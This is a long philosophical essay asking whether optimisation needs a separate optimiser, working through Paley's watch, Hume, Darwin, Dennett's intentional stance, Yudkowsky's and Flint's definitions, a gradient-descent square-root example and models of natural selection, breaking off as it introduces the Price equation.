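# Can optimisation happen without an optimiser?

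## The question and the terms it needs

If someone cuts a tree down at the base, the stump can sprout a new trunk and grow into a whole tree again. Nobody directs the regrowth, and the tree has no brain. Ant colonies that settle on short paths and markets that allocate goods also produce outcomes that look planned, though nobody planned them. Writers in biology, philosophy, economics and computer science often describe such cases as optimisation, but they disagree about whether optimisation needs an optimiser.

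An *optimisation process* moves a system towards a small set of outcomes that rank high on some measure, such as size for a tree or profit for a firm. An *optimiser* is a part of the system that does the optimising and can be distinguished from the part being optimised. When a robot carries a vase across a room, the robot is the optimiser and the vase is not. An *agent* is a system whose behaviour can be explained by the goals it pursues, and a *goal* is the outcome that such an explanation cites, as when someone says that a dog crossed the kitchen to get to its water bowl. People disagree about what else a system needs to count as an agent.

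A *target set* is the small set of states towards which a system tends, and a goal is more than that. For example, a ball in a valley has a target set (the bottom), but hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

### What "looks planned" means

Part of the impression comes from improbability. In *The ground of optimization*, an essay on what optimisation is in physical terms, Flint (2020) imagines a sealed block of space 100 metres on each side, containing soil, air and one tree. Nearly all possible arrangements of the atoms inside give a uniform haze of gas, and only a minute fraction give a living tree. But the exact positions in which billiard balls come to rest are also wildly improbable, and nobody suspects a plan behind them.

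So the outcome must also fit a function, meaning that its parts work together to produce some effect and would fail to produce it if they were much different. A watch easily meets this condition. The fit need not be perfect, since a watch that runs slow is still obviously for telling the time.

The last mark is recovery from disturbance. A tree stripped of its leaves keeps growing towards full size, perhaps with a different arrangement of branches, whereas billiard balls end up somewhere else if one is nudged in mid-roll.

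Something can have some of these marks without having all of them. An ordinary watch is improbable and well fitted, but it does not replace a gear that falls out. A ball in a valley returns to the bottom after a push, but nothing about this is improbable or intricate. Living things have all three marks, which is probably why they have been the central example for so long.

### The design argument and its rivals

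The clergyman William Paley made the classic inference from fit to a designer in *Natural Theology* (1802). He supposes that he finds a watch on a heath. For all he knows, a stone in the same place might have lain there for ever. He cannot say the same of the watch, because its spring, chain and wheels would produce no motion, or no useful motion, if their shape, size or order were different. He concludes that the watch had a maker "who comprehended its construction, and designed its use". He adds that this conclusion would hold even if he had never seen a watch made, if the watch kept bad time, or if he could not work out what some of its parts were for.

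Paley then applies the argument to organisms, mainly to the eye, which he compares with a telescope. Light bends less when it enters an eye from water than from air, so an eye under water needs a rounder lens, and fish have rounder lenses. The pupil widens in dim light and narrows in bright light, staying circular as it does so. Paley remarks that this adjustment goes well beyond the common watch, which someone has to reset by hand. The eye therefore shows recovery as well as fit, and on his reasoning the case for a maker is stronger than for the watch.

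Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* had already replied to the design argument. In it, a character named Cleanthes argues for design and another, Philo, raises doubts. The book was published in 1779, three years after Hume's death (Hume Texts Online) and before Paley presented his version of the argument, so it addresses the design argument in general.

Philo questions how much a fine product tells us about its maker. Someone who admires a ship will think highly of the carpenter, and may then discover that he is a dull workman who copied others, in a trade that had improved over many ages through trial and error. The ship is excellent even though no one person worked out its design. Philo also questions whether order needs a mind at all. Asked how order could come from something that does not perceive it, he answers that a tree passes order on to its offspring "without knowing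 the order", and that such cases are more common than cases of order from reason. He says that insisting all such order ultimately comes from design assumes the point at issue. A designer's mind would also contain orderly ideas, and their order would need explaining too.

Philo also sketches a positive alternative, in which a finite stock of matter keeps moving without guidance. It passes through one arrangement after another, most of them chaotic, until it falls into forms whose parts happen to sustain one another. Those forms last while the others break up, so an observer who arrives late sees only well-adjusted things.

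Cleanthes has a good answer to this. Bare survival might explain why an animal's parts hang together, but people could get by without two eyes and two ears, or without horses and dogs. Philo's scheme does look too weak here. When one of his forms fails, its matter goes back into the general churn, so there is no way to build on a partial success. (He does not claim much for the scheme himself, and says repeatedly that nobody has the data to settle such questions.)

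Natural selection supplies the missing step. As Gardner (2017) summarises it in *The purpose of adaptation*, heritable variations associated with greater survival and reproduction are more likely to accumulate in a population. A slight advantage is then enough, and later variations can add to it. In *My Religious Belief*, a passage from his autobiography, Darwin wrote that Paley's argument had once seemed conclusive to him but "fails, now that the law of natural selection has been discovered". He no longer thought that an intelligent being must have made the hinge of a bivalve shell, as a man makes the hinge of a door. He saw no more design in variation and selection than in the direction of the wind.

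Darwin's discovery showed that fitted complexity need not come from a designer, but some biologists still use the language of design. Gardner, an evolutionary biologist who rejects Paley's conclusion, writes of the "design objective" of organisms and argues that biologists cannot derive testable predictions without one. Darwin's discovery does not by itself settle whether such language is literally true.

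### Three questions, and three systems to try them on

Paley's maker does several jobs at once. He is separate from the watch, he has its construction in mind, and he means it to tell the time. Much later argument inherits the bundle, so that evidence for one of these things passes for evidence of the others. It helps to ask separately:

- Must some part of the system do the optimising?
- Must anything represent the target? That is, must there be some state that stands for the outcome and helps to steer the system towards it?
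- Must anything intend the target, in the sense of having it as a purpose?

Take a thermostat. A sensor tracks the temperature of the room. When this drops below the setting on the dial, a switch closes and the boiler runs, and when the room reaches the setting the switch opens. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer. Here there is plainly a part that does the optimising, since the control device and the boiler are distinct from the air they heat. The dial setting also represents the target, though only thinly. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, an essay on what it takes to have beliefs, points out that the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing inside the device makes its setting a setting *for heat*. As for intention, the householder who turned the dial had one, and the thermostat presumably has none.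 (Draw the boundary of the system around the householder as well and that answer changes.)

The answers are different for the tree. Flint considers two candidates for the part that does the optimising and rejects both. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it is not a thing inside the block of space and does not drive this one tree's growth. The tree's DNA looks more promising, but every cell carries a copy, changing a few copies hardly matters, and a strand of DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the rest of the tree to supply it.

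The point about copies shows only that no single copy is the optimiser. The point about machinery is stronger. If we include everything the DNA needs to have its effect, the supposed optimiser becomes the whole tree, and only the soil and the air are left for it to optimise. It is less clear whether the genome represents the target. The genome governs what cells do as they grow and divide, and contains no picture of the finished tree, but someone with a loose notion of representation could still count it as one. No one in this debate thinks that the tree intends anything in the way a person does.

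In the easy case, Flint imagines a crew of builders in a closed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the crew replaces them the next day. The crew does the optimising, the blueprint represents the house, and the builders intend to build it.

| System | Does a separate part do the optimising? | Does anything represent the target? | Does anything intend it? |
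|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and room | Yes, the control device with its boiler | Thinly, the dial setting | No |
| Tree | No, or none that anyone can cleanly mark off | Arguable, depending on what one makes of the genome | No |
| Builders and house | Yes, the crew | Yes, the blueprint and the crew's grasp of it | Yes |

All three systems reach a narrow range of outcomes and recover when something disturbs them, so recovery alone cannot show that there is a separate optimiser, let alone an intention. The table also shows why some disputes in this area make no progress. Two people may agree about every fact concerning a tree, yet one says that it does not really optimise, because it has no purpose in mind, and the other says that it does, because it regrows.

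### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do next.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. A chemist does this with an exotic material, as does a cook who knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the physical detail and assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method fails if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and then only the physical stance will help. Dennett also applies the design stance to kidneys, hearts and stamens, so his use of "design" does not imply a designer of Paley's kind.

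The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to observe, and then what it ought to want. The predictor then expects the agent to do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs. People routinely predict one another this way. It also works on a chess program, which will leave a knight alone if taking it would lose a rook a few moves later.

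The trouble with the intentional stance is that it works, to some degree, on nearly everything. Dennett applies it to clams, thermostats, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even lightning that "wants" the best path to ground. It could also be applied to a lectern, by saying that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett answers that these beliefs and desires give the predictor nothing new, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and made up the mental states to match. With people, animals and chess programs, the stance often yields predictions that nobody could make in practice any other way.

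One could object that this reflects only the limits of human predictors. Suppose Martians were so good at physics that they could forecast human behaviour particle by particle, without mentioning belief or desire. They would see people as engineers see thermostats, and people might then seem to have beliefs only in the eyes of less capable observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and vocal sounds, and the market will respond in almost the same way to all of them. In a description in terms of particles, these are unrelated events. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it then succeeds is an objective fact.

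On Dennett's account, we can adopt the intentional stance towards a system without first finding representations in it. He asks what would happen if engineers kept improving the thermostat by giving it eyes to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition would make it harder to unplug the device and use it to control a water tank. Its inner states would come to fit only one sort of surroundings, and at some point it would become natural to say that they represent those surroundings. On this view, a system needs rich representation for the stance to work well on it across many circumstances.

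*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory cues, and no single physiological explanation is likely to cover exactly those behaviours. "It wants food" does cover them, which justifies using that explanation. A simple thermostat does poorly by this standard, because a single mechanical explanation already covers every occasion on which the switch closes. The stricter condition seems useful because it includes the animal and excludes the thermostat without requiring anyone to settle what the animal has in its head.

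### The main positions

On one view, optimisation is a pattern in how a whole system behaves. Flint defines an optimising system by its tendency to move from a wide range of starting points to a small target set despite disturbances. He holds that it often makes no more sense to ask which part is the optimiser than to ask whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting". The tree clearly fits this definition. The ball in the valley fits it weakly, though some readers will find it too generous to count the ball at all. A reply in the online discussion *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* also treats optimisation as a matter of degree: a system is more of an optimiser the more reliably it converges on a target from any start and past any obstacle. The reply contrasts AlphaGo, a program that plays to win every game of Go, with a raw language model,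 whose behaviour changes radically with the opening prompt. According to the reply, an exact definition is an open research question.

Others require the system to contain a search through options or a representation of the target. That rules out the ball and probably the tree, and makes the thermostat a borderline case. The biologist Ernst Mayr took a similar view of purpose. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, recounts Mayr's example of a warbler that set off south from New Hampshire on 25 August. Mayr held that the bird need not have a goal. It migrates because ancestors with the same heritable behaviour reproduced successfully, and in his view there is no real purpose without intention or representation. AI researchers set a similar requirement when they define a *mesa-optimiser* as a trained system that itself searches among options using an objective it represents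 internally. It is hard to say what counts as representing, because Dennett's thermostat acquires the ability so gradually.

On another view, talk of goals is a description that observers find useful. Woodford calls the biological version "methodological teleology", which holds that biologists speak as if organisms had purposes because the full causal story is too cumbersome to tell every time, and that what they say is not strictly true. He counts Dennett's design stance as an instance. Dennett resists that reading, at least for the intentional stance. He accepts that two observers with different interests might describe the same person's beliefs differently and predict about equally well, but denies that this makes either pattern less real.

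These positions conflict less than their defenders sometimes suggest, because they are partly about different words. Someone can consistently hold that the regrowing tree is a case of optimisation, that it contains no optimiser, and that calling it an agent is at best a convenience. The substantive disagreement is about which facts to rely on when predicting what a system will do in untested circumstances: its record of recovering from disturbances, its inner workings, or the success so far of treating it as if it had a goal.

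## Defining optimisation by where a system ends up

One way to find out whether optimisation needs an optimiser is to define it without mentioning anything inside the system, then see what qualifies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alex Flint, who both write about AI theory, have each proposed such a definition. Yudkowsky's depends on how improbable the outcome is, and Flint's on whether the system still reaches that outcome after being disturbed.

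### How many outcomes would have been as good?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a measure, which gives the size of any set of outcomes. If the number of outcomes is finite, the measure can be a count. The optimisation power, in bits, is log₂(1/p), where p is the fraction of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred.

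Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes. A process that reaches the best one has p = 1/1,024, which is 10 bits, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. The 32nd best outcome gives p = 32/1,024, or 5 bits. The worst gives p = 1, or 0 bits, since every outcome is at least as good. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's, and even one in a trillion is only about 40 bits.

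The formula works with any ranking, so someone has to decide whose preferences to use. If we reverse the ranking of the 1,024 outcomes, the same process that scored 10 bits now scores 0. Yudkowsky means the ranking to be that of the agent or process itself. This works when we can ask a person what she wants, but often we have to infer the preferences from the outcomes, and then it is easy to choose preferences that fit whatever happened. After 30 coin flips, one could claim that a mind wanted exactly the string that came up and scored 30 bits.

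Yudkowsky answers that a claim about preferences is justified only if it shortens the total description of what we observe, even after we add the length of the claim. Naming one particular string of 30 flips takes 30 bits, and knowing that a mind wanted it then saves 30 bits, so there is no gain. He also requires that no better description leaves out optimisation. We don't need to say that a coin that always lands heads wants heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. This is close to Dennett's answer about the lectern, and Yudkowsky likewise offers it as a guide to when to take the intentional stance. He accepts that the answer depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind might predict people as if they were machinery, without mentioning what they want.

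The measure does not account for effort. Someone who draws 1,000 outcomes at random and keeps the best will typically score about 10 bits, as will someone who works out an equally good answer on the first attempt. Commenters on the post objected, and one added that finding the highest of many peaks seems harder than climbing a single hill, even if both summits are equally improbable. Yudkowsky treats the impressiveness of a solution as a separate, messier matter. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once, whereas the machine has to optimise every game afresh.

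He also says that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence of an optimisation process. One commenter pointed out that to draw this inference, we need to know how well an optimiser would have done, as well as how well chance would have done. If we know that any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 times.

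### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, criticises a family of definitions in which he includes Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random.

A bottle cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in, yet it seems to optimise for water being in the bottle, because without it the water would probably evaporate or spill. Filan admits that this example is not very compelling, because Yudkowsky's requirement about better descriptions already excludes the cap, which is more simply described as "a rigid object of a certain shape". But he is uneasy about relying on this requirement, since surely a system could perform imperfectly, in complicated ways that anyone could predict from its source code,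 and still be an optimiser.

His other example, his own liver, is harder to dismiss. A liver is too complicated for a short mechanical description. If his stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine anything the liver could do to make the balance much higher. By the definition, it therefore optimises his income. It seems much more accurate to say that it deals with toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion. Filan can explain the connection with money without treating income as the liver's goal, since digestion keeps him alive and he has to be alive to earn.

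In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the test also fails in the other direction, by excluding things that do optimise. The name comes from thought experiments in which someone seems responsible for an act although she could not have done otherwise. In a simple version, one robot puts a vase on a shelf while another stands by, ready to do it if the first is missing. Without the first robot, the vase would still end up on the shelf, so by the test the first robot optimised nothing, even though it put the vase there.

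Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, perhaps to an explicit internal search, and should ideally let someone detect optimisation in source code without running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that to the best of his knowledge nobody had developed such a definition. One commenter took the opposite view, using the example of a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms that is dedicated to staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap comes off when someone twists it, but an outside observer could see this one stay on in a far wider range of circumstances, including hostile ones.

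### Basins and disturbances

Flint's *The ground of optimization* similarly defines an optimising system as one that reaches its target set despite disturbances. Flint calls the larger set of starting states from which it does so the *basin of attraction*. The system must include everything involved, so we study the robot together with the vase.

For the ball in the valley, the basin is every position in the valley. The ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but it would not if someone turned it into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system withstand more kinds of disturbance, though the target and the basin of ball positions stay the same. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, gravity alone will leave the ball stuck behind it, but the robot can lift the ball over. Flint concludes that optimisation comes in degrees, with the ball alone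 near the weak end.

He describes optimising systems by three properties:

- *Robustness*: how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- *Duality*: how far we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on.
- *Retargetability*: whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimising system.

The robot scores high on duality and retargetability. It is clearly separate from the ball, and flipping the sign in a few critical computations could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. But the robot also introduces new weaknesses, because one wrong bit in its memory might stop it altogether, while few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling. A system can gain robustness in some respects and lose it in others, so robustness is not really a single number.

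Nobody can redirect the bare ball with a microscopic change. The tree from the sealed chamber, which has no separable optimiser on Flint's account, is somewhere in between. He says that changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all of its cells at once. This is true of a grown tree, but one small mutation could have done it when the tree was a single fertilised cell. How easily we can retarget a system may therefore depend on when we try.

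Billiard balls and satellites fail Flint's test because they do not recover from a nudge. A nudged satellite, for example, stays in its new orbit. The bottle cap fails too, because the water must start in the bottle to end up there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. If a water molecule gets out, the cap does not bring it back.

Flint counts a person earning money, taken together with the economy, as an optimising system, but he rejects the question of whether the liver is the optimiser, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He seems to give up too early, because his own test can help answer Filan's question of what, if anything, the liver optimises for. If someone empties the bank account, the person may look for extra work, but the liver carries on as before. If someone changes the blood's chemistry, the liver responds, within limits, in ways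 that tend to restore it. The liver and the blood together are therefore a plausible optimising system, with a target related to blood chemistry rather than the bank balance.

### The square root of two, in full

Flint also gives the example of a short program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)², which is never negative and equals zero when x² = 2. The program starts with the guess x = 1. At each step it calculates the slope of the function, 4x(x² − 2), and moves the guess downhill by 0.001 times the slope. This method is called *gradient descent*. The program stops when the slope is smaller than 0.00000001 in size.

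At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The slope there is about −3.98, which gives roughly 1.008. The guess reaches about 1.29 after 100 steps and about 1.39 after 200. Near the answer, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error. The program stops after about 1,300 steps, with the guess within a billionth of √2.

If somebody overwrites the guess with 5 at step 200, the next guess is 4.54, because the slope at 5 is 460, and the one after that is about 4.20. A hundred steps later the guess is below 1.6, and it then settles on √2 from above. The final answer is 1.41421356 to eight decimal places, the same as in the undisturbed run. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they were using, so Flint is right to call this recovery unusual.

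He goes too far about the size of the basin, however. He says that the first guess can be any number whatsoever, and he gives the starting set as every number the computer can represent. To see what really happens, we can rewrite a step of the program as

new x = x × (1.008 − 0.004x²).

The sign and size of the factor in brackets determine what the guess does next.

| Starting guess | What happens | Where it ends |
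|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises steadily | √2 |
| 0 | The slope is zero, so the program stops at once | 0 |
| −0.01 | Moves away from zero and stays negative | −√2 |
| 16 | Jumps to −0.256 and stays negative | −√2 |
| 22 | Jumps to about −20.4, then 13.5, then 3.8 | √2 |
| 23 | Jumps to about −25.5, then 40.5, then −225 | Nowhere, as the guesses grow until the program fails |

Zero is a local maximum of the function, but the slope there is zero, so a guess of exactly zero stays put, as it would at a minimum. Negative guesses near zero go to −√2, which minimises the function equally well but is not the number that the user asked for. If the guess is more than about 15.87 in either direction, x² is above 252 and the factor is negative, so the step flips the sign of the guess. If the guess is more than about 22.4 in either direction, x² is above 502 and the factor is below −1, so each step overshoots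 by more than the last.

The same limits apply to disturbances. Overwrite the guess with −1 halfway through and the program will report −√2.

This is consistent with Flint's definition, since he says that every basin has an edge. The program reaches √2 from any positive guess below about 15.87, except guesses so small that the slope is already under the stopping threshold. But the basin depends on the whole program, including the step size, so we cannot work it out from the function alone. With a step size ten times smaller, the guesses would diverge only if they started above about 70.7, and the program would take about ten times as long.

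The program also has a line that calculates (x² − 2)², but no later line uses the result, so deleting it would not change the guesses. Replacing the 2 in the slope formula with a 3 makes the program find √3 instead. So the system is easy to retarget, even though it never uses the quantity it minimises.

### How small is a small target?

A target set has to be smaller than its basin, but it is not obvious what "smaller" means. If the number of states is finite, we can count them. But a valley and the last millimetre at its bottom both contain infinitely many positions, so we need a measure to compare their sizes. Yudkowsky explicitly asks for a measure, while Flint mostly relies on the reader's sense of which sets are small.

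This freedom is easy to abuse. Suppose we give a program a million bits of spare memory and have it set them all to zero at every step. There are now 2 to the power of 1,000,000 times as many starting states, and the target is no bigger than before. By a simple count of states, the program has become a vastly more powerful optimiser, even though it is no more useful.

In classical mechanics, the volume of a set of exact states of every particle never changes as a closed system develops (Liouville's theorem). This volume seems to be a neutral measure of size, but if we use it, no basin can shrink into a smaller target. When the ball comes to rest, its position has become more predictable, but its energy has gone into the jiggling of molecules in the ground, so the target is small only if we ignore those molecules.

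Yudkowsky had already recognised this. He imagines a switch that will save or destroy the world, and an operation that forces it into the right position. The second law of thermodynamics requires the operation to move a bit of disorder somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat whose state nobody cares about. On his account, optimisation moves disorder from variables that someone cares about to variables that they don't, so the variables have to be chosen before optimisation can be identified.

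This causes a difficulty for Flint. He says that the universe, as it runs down towards equilibrium, is not an optimising system, or is at most an extremely weak one, because nearly all possible states are already close to equilibrium. We could say the same about the ball if we counted the molecules around it. He is consistent only if we are allowed to choose coarse variables for the valley but not for the universe. He addresses a related worry, that every sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays, by suggesting that we assume an outside power source or set a time limit.

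We should state the variables and the measure in advance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, makes the baseline explicit by assuming a default distribution over outcomes. This distribution represents what we expect if we do nothing or take some default action. People can still choose different defaults, but they can then see why their numbers differ.

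### Solvers that never improve a guess

We could also find √2 without a sequence of guesses. A program could find a formula for the slope of (x² − 2)², set it to zero, solve for x to get 0, √2 and −√2, and return the positive solution with the lowest value. This looks like optimisation because it solves the same problem, but the program has no estimate that we could disturb halfway through, and it never moves from worse answers to better ones.

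A defender of Flint can reply that the computer still has a trajectory, from a state without the answer in memory to a state with it. But the same is true of a program that adds up a column of figures, and overwriting an intermediate result would spoil either program. The trajectory therefore lacks the recovery that made Flint's definition interesting.

It seems better to separate two things people mean by "optimise", finding the best option and improving step by step. Yudkowsky's measure suits the algebraic solver because it uses only the final outcome, but it doesn't account for recovery. Flint's definition suits the ball and the tree, but barely applies to a solver that gets the answer in one step.

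### Does everything that settles down count?

In the mathematics of dynamical systems, an *attractor* is a set of states towards which a system tends from many starting points. Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to this one. A reviewer of his essay argues that the two are the same, because if every starting point in the basin leads to the target, a disturbance that doesn't push the system out of the basin cannot stop it from getting there, and the clause about disturbances is redundant. The reviewer seems right, at least for a system that includes everything and suffers a single disturbance.

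The reviewer's bigger complaint is that the definition is too broad. Under it, bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming optimises for higher temperatures. On the reviewer's view, an agent must also be able to *learn*, meaning that it can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. This is a good reason to distinguish optimising systems from agents, which Flint already does. He says explicitly that a tree is an optimising system and not a goal-directed agent.

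Dovetail, a research group that studies what agents are, accepts that attractors count as optimisers under this definition. Its page *Defining optimization* describes them as "boring optimization". People usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive, and a ball rolling downhill is neither. The group looks for more interesting cases among agents. This is reasonable as long as nobody takes the word "optimiser" to imply something clever.

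### Who picks the target?

One objection is that, after any event, we can say the system was optimising for exactly what happened. Dovetail does not regard this objection as a serious threat, but thinks a good definition should make clear why it is wrong. Flint's definition partly does this by requiring that the system reach the same target from other starting points as well.

But we still have some freedom in choosing the target. Flint excludes billiard balls because they do not return to any particular arrangement. They do all stop moving, though, and disturbing them only delays this. If we choose "every ball at rest" as the target, the billiard table qualifies. The same goes for the satellite, whose orbit is very slowly decaying in the thin upper atmosphere. It does not tend to return to its old orbit, but it does tend to end up as wreckage on the ground. This raises the question of whether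 optimisation is relative to the observer's *frame*, meaning how they describe the system, and the same question comes up for agency.

Some goals also lack a target set. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible has no target speed, and the person earning money in Flint's example has no target bank balance. For such cases, Flint describes a continuous gradient instead of a fixed end point. It is more natural here to rank the states and ask whether the system moves up the ranking.

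### Rankings in place of targets

Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* takes this approach, using two orderings. The *state ordering* ranks any two different states, and it is transitive, so if B is above A and C is above B, then C is above A. The *time ordering* puts moments in order from earlier to later. An optimising system is one whose states move up the state ordering as time passes. In the square-root program, we can rank guesses by how low they make (x² − 2)². The guesses climb this ranking throughout the undisturbed run. In the run where someone overwrites the guess with 5, they drop sharply at that point and then climb again.

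Dovetail's *Optimization* warns against assuming that anyone holds the preferences the state ordering seems to describe, because an optimising system may contain no optimiser for whom the higher states are better. To speak of an *optimiser*, we need the states to have some notion of location, so that we can attribute the optimisation to a particular region. The question of whether there is a separate optimiser then becomes whether we can attribute the system's movement up the ordering to one region of it. We can for the robot and the vase, but for the tree we have not found such a region smaller than the tree itself.

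An ordering is enough to show that a system is climbing, but not how strongly. If one system rises three places and another rises thirty, we cannot tell which achieved more without a measure, because the thirty places might be trivially close together. Adding a probability measure lets us count bits again. Dovetail uses "power" only for bits per unit of time, as physicists use it for energy per unit of time. This is easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's "optimisation power", which does not involve time.

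Requiring only an ordering also lets too many processes count as optimisation. If a process never repeats a state, we could rank its states in the order they occurred, and every step would move it up the ranking. Dovetail's definition refers to a *given* ordering, so someone has to supply one. The definition also does not require recovery, and the group treats robustness as a further quantity to measure once a system contains an optimiser. This seems odd, since the tree has no separate optimiser and recovers better than most machines.

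Optimisation has no agreed definition. *Defining optimization* reports that people tend to feel they recognise optimisation when they see it but have found it hard to define, and Dovetail still lists the definition among its core research problems. In *About this wiki*, Altair, who writes the wiki for Dovetail, asks readers to take its statements about optimisation as opinion, because most researchers would agree with very few claims in the field without changes.

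### An answer or a stipulation?

Flint's conclusion that optimisation does not need an optimiser follows partly from how he defines it. He puts everything relevant inside the system and asks only how the whole behaves, so nothing could fail to qualify for lack of an optimiser. Someone who thinks optimising means choosing with a target in mind can reject the definition without being wrong about how balls or trees behave. To that extent, he has decided how to use the word "optimisation". He acknowledges this about intention, which he sets aside to work within his definition.

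But once we have fixed the variables and the target, we have to find out by observation, not by definition, whether a tree will grow back after someone cuts it down and whether damage to one small part will stop the whole process. The tree does recover, and Flint could not find a separate part of it that does the optimising. So reliable convergence on a small target does not require a separable optimiser, whatever we call that convergence. The tree's tendency to regrow does not explain how it came to have such a target.

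## How selection produces fitted outcomes, and where it stops

A damaged tree regrows because of how its cells respond, and they respond that way because trees that regrew left more descendants than trees that didn't. This history is an example of a *selection process*, in which variants arise repeatedly and some are kept more often than others. A person can choose which variants to keep, as a pigeon breeder does, but selection also happens when nobody chooses.

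Individual organisms vary, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Offspring tend to inherit the differences, so a successful parent's advantage can persist after it dies. Each round of variation starts from what the last round left, so changes can accumulate. Philo's scheme lacked this accumulation and could not build on a partial success.

### A 10% advantage

A variant's *fitness* is its expected rate of reproduction or retention in its environment. Suppose a population of bacteria contains two variants. Each A leaves 1.1 descendants per generation on average, and each B leaves 1. If p is A's share of the population, then

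new p = p × 1.1 / (1.1p + 1 × (1 − p)).

In the discrete *replicator equation*, a variant's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the mean fitness of the whole population.

If we start with 1,000 As and 99,000 Bs, the next generation has 1,100 As and 99,000 Bs, so A's share rises from 1% to just under 1.1%. The ratio of As to Bs grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. To get from 1:99 to 99:1, it has to grow 9,801-fold, which takes 97 generations.

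| Generation | A's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 75 | 92.8% |
| 97 | 99.05% |

Nothing in this process compares A with B. Each bacterium divides at its own rate and would do the same if the other variant were absent. We calculate the mean fitness to turn numbers into shares, but the bacteria's growth doesn't depend on that calculation. In nature the variants often affect each other, for instance by eating the same food, but that doesn't require anything to rank them. So the population reliably ends up in a narrow set of states without a separate optimiser or any representation of those states.

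The equation assumes a population so large that luck averages out. But luck matters a great deal to a new mutant, because it starts as a single individual. In the Moran model, a standard model in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, a lone mutant with a 10% advantage takes over a large population only about 1 time in 11, and otherwise its line dies out.

### Dawkins's weasel

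The replicator equation describes only changes in the proportions of variants that already exist. For something like an eye to evolve, new variants have to keep arising from the old ones. The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program written to produce a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL".

The line has 28 characters, and each can be one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. If only the exact line counts as success, producing it takes 133 bits of optimisation on Yudkowsky's measure. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about 10³⁰ years to find the line by drawing whole strings at random.

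His program instead starts with one random string and copies it many times with occasional errors. It keeps whichever copy is closest to the line, however slight the resemblance, then repeats the process with that copy. In one run it reached the line at generation 43.

The difference comes from keeping partial successes. Guessing one character takes 27 tries on average, so guessing 28 characters one after another, and keeping each when it is right, takes about 756 tries. Someone who has to get them all right at once faces 27 multiplied by itself 28 times. (Dawkins's description doesn't have the program lock correct letters in place, but keeping the best copy each time has a similar effect.)

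Dawkins warned that the example is misleading in one important way, because the program selects strings by their resemblance to a distant target that he had written in himself. Evolution has no such target, and only survival or reproduction matters in each generation. On the questions that Paley's watchmaker raised, the weasel program has a part that chooses, a stored representation of the target and a programmer who intends it. So it is good evidence that accumulation is fast, but it can't show that accumulation works without a target. Dawkins later described programs that evolve spider webs, which are a better model in this respect because they score each web by the flies it catches. Nobody has to specify the shape of a good web, though somebody still has to choose the scoring rule.

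The program also depends on closer matches having higher fitness. If every string except the exact line had the same fitness, keeping the best copy would be no better than guessing. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes a simplified version of Hinton and Nowlan's model that has this problem. Each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one string brings any benefit. A random string has about a one in a million chance of matching it, so a small population will probably never find it.

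Hinton and Nowlan then let each individual try random changes to its own bits during its lifetime. Those that start closer to the right string are more likely to find it, so they leave more offspring. The offspring inherit the original string, not the improved one. The population still moves towards the target because the lifetime changes make fitness rise gradually as the inherited string gets closer, and selection needs that gradual rise.

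### The Price equation

The replicator equation follows the shares of fixed types. The geneticist George Price found a more general equation, which follows the average value of any trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

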